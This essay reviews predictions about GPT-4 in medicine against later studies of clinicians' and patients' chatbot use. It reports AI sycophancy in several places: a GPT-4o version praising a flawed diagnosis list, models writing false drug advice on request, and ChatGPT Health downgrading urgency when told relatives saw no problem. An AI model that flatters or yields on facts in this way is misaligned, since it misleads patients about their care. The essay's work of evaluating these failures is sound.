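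Surveys from the period suggest that use for diagnosis was much rarer. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease et al., 2024) found that 20% of about 1,000 British general practitioners used such tools in their practice, and that 28% of those users, or about 6% of all the doctors surveyed, used them to suggest diagnoses. Use has surely grown since early 2024, but surveys that measure only whether doctors "use AI" count those who dictate notes together with those who ask for a diagnosis.

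It also matters whether the hospital knows that its doctors are using chatbots. Kohane was struck that Murray and Longhurst carefully reviewed every AI tool for their institutions while doctors were using chatbots on their phones all the time. According to Intelligibberish, the Stanford and Harvard researchers call this "shadow AI" and blame it on approved tools that load slowly or require several logins.

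Goldberg thought that if the tools help, hospitals should offer them to everybody. Hospitals also have a practical reason to do so, because they can't learn from advice they never see. Kohane has proposed a log, like an aircraft's black box, that would record which version of an AI gave the advice and what information it had. Without something like this, a hospital can't tell whether its doctors' private use of chatbots prevents more errors than it causes.

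### A second set of eyes

Lee and his coauthors predicted that AI would catch medical mistakes, such as wrong drug doses. In 2025 Lee said, "I expected to see a lot more of that than we are." He had just played a recording of Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford physician, describing a visit summary with the wrong dose of Tylenol. She spotted the error herself, then asked ChatGPT whether the summary had any mistakes, and it found the same one.

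When Kohane's former student Atul Butte was diagnosed with a rare tumor, Kohane gave GPT-4 the diagnosis and the tumor's mutations and asked about treatment. GPT-4's response described the mutations as unusual for that tumor and questioned the diagnosis, which turned out to be wrong. Butte's doctors changed his treatment. Such stories show that AI can catch serious errors, but people rarely tell the stories in which it raised a false alarm or missed something.

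The AI also has to contradict doctors when they are wrong. Lee tests each new model by giving it a made-up patient and a list of possible diagnoses with two deliberate mistakes, a factual error and an omission. He said in 2025 that the good models all understood the task but getting them to tell him he was wrong "seems really hard". One version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew for sycophancy, praised his list for its creativity.

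Bubeck thought doctors shouldn't have to ask AI for help. He wanted it to run in the background and send notifications, but few enough that doctors wouldn't learn to ignore them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a system much like this at Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The software, built on GPT-4o, read the electronic record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. When the signal was red, the clinician had to look at the advice before continuing.

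The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. This is the best evidence for Lee's forecast, because the patients were real and the advice could change their care. But OpenAI helped run the study, and the reviewers saw only what clinicians had written down. If the software prompted clinicians to keep fuller records, some of the errors it appeared to prevent may have been gaps in the notes. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. Penda and the nonprofit PATH planned a randomized trial of the effect on patients' health.

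The strongest trials of AI as a second reader tested specialized image software, not the general-purpose models Lee wrote about. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The AI had one narrow job and a fixed place in the routine. Lee correctly forecast what general-purpose models could do, but he was too optimistic about how soon hospitals would build them into their work.

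### Lee's newer forecasts

Lee has since made bolder predictions. In 2025 he said there would always be a need for human doctors, but "not for their skills", which machines would increasingly replace. He expected that patients would one day be shocked if a doctor tried to do something herself instead of leaving it to the computer. He thought people would still want a trusted authority figure, and he wasn't sure they would ever see a machine as one.

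The diagnostic studies make the first part plausible for some skills, and there is already a hint that replacement could weaken doctors' own abilities. In a colonoscopy study cited by Sánchez, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. But if doctors do lose skills this way, they will be less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

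Lee does not yet insist that doctors use generative AI in every case. When Goldberg asked if he would accept a doctor who didn't use it, Lee said he would want it as a second opinion for a complex or mysterious illness. The evidence for generative AI is also strongest for that use.

Lee's other main prediction is that doctors will draw on the records of similar patients. A doctor would ask how the 500 people most like her patient were diagnosed and treated, and how they fared. He said he saw no barriers to this and expected it "within our lifetimes", which leaves decades for the prediction to come true. The Stanford service whose answers were used to judge GPT-4's in 2023 was already doing something similar with human experts.

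One barrier is that records don't explain why patients got different treatments. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, the people who took it will have died more often, even if it helped them. An AI that only counts outcomes among similar patients would advise against the drug. The technology is also young. Stanford researchers wrote in January 2026 that models trained on health records were at a stage roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two predecessors of ChatGPT, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’*.

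At the end of the podcast series in August 2025, Lee said that in two years he would like to see all the data that doctors and nurses laboriously record "actually amount to something meaningful in the care of patients". He called this possible but didn't predict it, and he didn't say what would count as meaningful. One fair test in August 2027 would be whether any large health system can show, in a randomized trial, that advice drawn from its own records has made patients healthier.

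## Patients asking AI directly

Goldberg wrote the book's fifth chapter, *The AI-Augmented Patient*. In a passage that Lee read out on his podcast, she predicted that the public would want to use GPT-4 for medical questions "a lot", but warned that leaving patients to use it on their own could go badly. According to Greenspun (2023), in *new book on chatgpt in medicine*, the chapter also quotes Jim Weinstein, a health equity specialist at Microsoft. Weinstein thought GPT-4 could be a valuable partner for the 100 million Americans on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

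Lee's own claims were mostly about understanding information and preparing for appointments. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2023), he described giving GPT-4 his blood test results and asking what he should raise with his doctor. During his father's last illness, he and his two sisters squabbled over how to use a 15-minute call with a specialist. They gave GPT-4 their father's test results, notes and medication list and asked it for the best questions. Lee said this "brought the temperature down" between them.

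He was more cautious about access. He called putting the best medical information into everybody's hands equally a dream, and said he had come to realize that it wouldn't be easy. By 2025 he was summarizing the book more boldly, saying in *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI*, with deBronkart and Farr, that he and his coauthors on the book had suggested AI could be a lifeline, especially for people without easy access to care.

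Lee's example of GPT-4 explaining an insurer's statement contains two errors that Lee didn't comment on. In the answer as Lee and colleagues printed it, the plan allowed $116.62 and paid $102.23, which left the patient owing $24.39. The difference is $14.39. GPT-4 also wrote that the $24.39 included $33.38 in adjustments, which is impossible. Its general explanation of such statements was fine, but it would have misled a patient who wanted to know whether the bill was right.

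### How many people ask, and why

At a book event at Harvard's Countway Library in 2023, Kohane said that patients would use AI whether or not the medical establishment adopted it. He was right. DeBronkart, a cancer survivor who campaigns for patients' access to their data, cited an Israeli study from around the end of 2024 which found that 18% of adults, and 25% of those under 25, regularly used AI for medical questions.

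Later figures are higher. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research group, about a third of adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The company published that number when it launched a health product, and "wellness" includes requests for gym routines. Even so, uptake is far higher than hospitals have achieved with the tools they chose.

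Most users in the KFF poll turned to AI for a quick answer, but roughly a fifth said the cost of care was a major reason. Kohane emphasized the shortage of doctors, telling Lee on Microsoft Research's podcast in 2025 that even young doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital couldn't find a primary care physician. People who face a long wait send a chatbot a picture of their rash instead. He thought the book hadn't said enough about this.

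OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. This is weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because they can't reach a doctor. A clinic that opens for nine hours on weekdays is closed for about 60% of most people's waking hours, so the figure is only a little higher than it would be if people asked at random times while awake.

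### The missing products

Despite all this use, Lee said in mid-2025 that he and his coauthors had expected "a lot more to be happening", particularly for consumers. Goldberg called this by far her biggest frustration. She wanted a product that let patients load their whole medical record without worrying about privacy and ask about it as they would ask a specialist. As far as she could tell, nobody offered one.

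DeBronkart's examples show why she wanted it. James Cummings, whose two children have rare genetic mutations, deals with four hospitals that all use Epic's records software but can't see each other's data, so he combines the records himself. Courtney Hofmann's son had seen 17 doctors in three years before she typed everything into ChatGPT one night. She then founded a company to automate collecting records.

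Technology companies filled much of this gap within a year. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where Americans can connect their medical records and anyone can add data from fitness apps. OpenAI said it wouldn't train its main models on these conversations. The same month, Anthropic let paying US users connect their records to its Claude models. Microsoft followed in March with Copilot Health, which can draw on records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and clinics.

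Goldberg's complaint about loading records is therefore out of date, at least in the United States, but the complaint about privacy still holds. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, applies to hospitals and insurers but generally not to companies that patients give their own records to, so patients have to rely on those companies' promises.

Lee counted the idea that AI would empower patients as a "hit" but said he had missed the question in the book of who would use it and when. Christina Farr, a health investor, had told him that technology does best when people are already absorbed in their health, such as during pregnancy, menopause or cancer treatment. Goldberg didn't think this was a miss, because she thought there were plenty of such moments and too few good products.

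### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of whether chatbots help the public. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine being ill. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine.

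Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that some of the advantage disappeared because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition at some point in the conversation about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, depending on the model, compared with 95% when they had the full text.

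The larger loss came afterwards, when users had to choose among the models' answers. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were right. Users had no good way to tell which were right, and many settled on a wrong condition even though the model had named the correct one.

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

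Physicians with GPT-4 also scored far below GPT-4 alone in the trial by Goh and colleagues, but the problem is more serious here because the users couldn't judge the answers. The study also shows a weakness of the usual tests. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, the simulated patients did better than the real people.

The trial may understate how well patients would do with AI, for two reasons. First, the participants weren't ill, and somebody with a terrible headache is less likely to forget to mention it than somebody who was paid a small sum to read about one. Second, the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that alone can't help much, because the old ones already scored 95% when given the full facts. A model that asks for the missing facts and then gives clear advice would help more. Until somebody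 repeats the trial with current models and real patients, the fairest reading is that Lee was right about the models' medical knowledge, but the book underestimated how hard it is for people to get useful answers from them.

### When to go to the hospital

Patients at home often need to know how urgent a problem is more than what it is called. In 2023 early users complained that GPT-4 was too cautious. Greenspun, a friend of two of the book's authors, told it he had a lump on his head, then added that he had been drinking and had woken up on a tile floor. Each time, GPT-4 told him to get medical attention. He predicted that it would send Medicaid patients to emergency rooms and raise costs, whereas Weinstein had hoped it would cut waste.

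A 2026 test found the opposite fault. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52% of the emergency cases as less urgent than they were. For example, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Its suicide warnings were also unreliable, appearing more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one.

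OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it keeps improving the model. *Evaluation Format, Not Model Capability, Drives Triage Failure* (2026) gives the first point some support. It argues that the test worked too much like an exam, because the model had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. It tested five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios. Accuracy rose by about six percentage points when the messages read like a patient's and the models could answer freely. The models handled diabetic ketoacidosis correctly every time, and their accuracy on an asthma case rose from 48% to 80%.

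So 52% is probably too high an estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use. But the second team didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and it wrote the patients' messages. The Oxford trial suggests real patients write worse ones. A chatbot that gets an asthma attack wrong one time in five is also not reliable enough to use alone.

### From scolding to flattery

Lee saw early that people would find AI empathetic. His colleague Greg Moore, a radiologist, had a friend with late-stage pancreatic cancer who wanted an experimental treatment instead of the chemotherapy her specialists advised. The specialists asked Moore to talk to her, and he asked GPT-4 what to say. Its advice was useful, and when he thanked it, its reply included a question about how he was holding up. Lee found this awe-inspiring and disturbing.

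He also cited *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which found that chatbot answers were almost ten times as likely as doctors' to be rated empathetic. Lee overstated the result a little by crediting it to GPT-4, when the researchers had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The questions came from Reddit, and health professionals rated the answers, not the patients themselves. The chatbot's answers were also about four times as long as the doctors'. Lee himself thought this kind of length explained much of the result. In Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023), he said a machine has a "tireless ability" to add personal touches.

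Kohane was less impressed. He had learned in medical school that some of the most popular doctors are popular for their empathy and aren't necessarily the best. If patients judge advice by its warmth, wrong advice may do more harm coming from a warm chatbot than from a cold one.

Lee says he did not anticipate AI's sycophancy. His first experience had suggested the opposite. In the fall of 2022 he asked Davinci3 to pretend to be Kohane in a chat with Kohane's elderly mother, because he wondered if it could keep his own father company. It objected that this would be deceptive, played along only when he insisted, and afterwards wrote that "Zak and his mother deserve better than that". Kohane said his long arguments with it about biology made him trust it more.

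OpenAI then trained the model to be safer and more polite. Lee said at Harvard in 2023 that the early version would argue with users and accuse them of being wrong, sometimes when it was plainly wrong itself. He said this had been "beaten out of the system", which made him sad, but he thought the new version was safer for medicine. He had noticed the change in manner before the book came out, but didn't foresee how far it would go.

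In 2025 he explained sycophancy as somehow related to following instructions. Early GPT-4 would silently ignore a request and do something else, which made it useless for tasks that take hours. Developers therefore trained models to do as they are told, but a model that always does so may also go along with the user's mistakes.

User ratings are another cause, because developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to like being agreed with. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

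*When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on medical information. The researchers asked five models to write, for instance, that people should avoid Tylenol because of new side effects and take acetaminophen instead. These are the same drug, and the researchers had checked that the models could identify such pairs. The GPT models complied every time, and the model that complied least still did so in 42% of cases. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, the best ones rejected nearly all of these requests, but few patients would think to add such an instruction.

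The test of ChatGPT Health had a similar result in a more realistic setting. In borderline cases, mentioning that family or friends thought the symptoms were nothing serious made the model much more likely to change its advice, usually toward less urgent care. This is a problem for patients who talk themselves out of going to the hospital, because they may need to be told to go.

Goldberg suggested that some flattery might be useful, since much of health care consists of persuading patients to do what is good for them. The idea is worth testing, but it would require a model that keeps an agreeable tone without changing its factual claims to please the patient. Training on user ratings tends to produce the agreeable tone but also makes models more likely to give way on facts.

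### Whether people without a doctor gain most

In 2025 Goldberg recalled Moore's argument in the book that half the planet has no health care but most people have a cellphone. She now feared that AI was making inequality worse, because the people using it for their health were better connected and better off. One example was deBronkart, whom she admired but considered exceptional, "an off-the-charts, brilliant patient". Kohane answered that inequality was already severe without AI, citing Harvard professors he knew who were paying at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for a private doctor.

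Usage data show that poorer and more isolated people do use chatbots. In the KFF poll, lower-income users were more likely than others to say they had turned to AI because they couldn't afford care. OpenAI counts nearly 600,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States that are more than half an hour's drive from a hospital. But it gives no rate per resident, so it's unclear whether people there use ChatGPT more or less than people in cities.

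Even if all patients used AI equally, they wouldn't necessarily get equally good advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. These changes made four models 7% to 9% more likely to tell the patient to manage the problem at home. People who write in a second language or have little schooling would presumably get this worse advice more often. The newest products also favor people who already have a doctor, because people who have never had one have no medical record to connect.

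Kohane says AI should be compared with the medicine people have now. By that standard, a chatbot can help somebody who can't see a doctor if it is better than a search engine and the advice of relatives. The Oxford team made roughly that comparison, and the chatbots did no better. The best results from a poor country come from Penda Health in Nairobi, where clinicians used the AI and patients had already reached a clinic. The forecast was right that people who never reach a clinic would use chatbots, but there is still no good evidence that their health is better for it.
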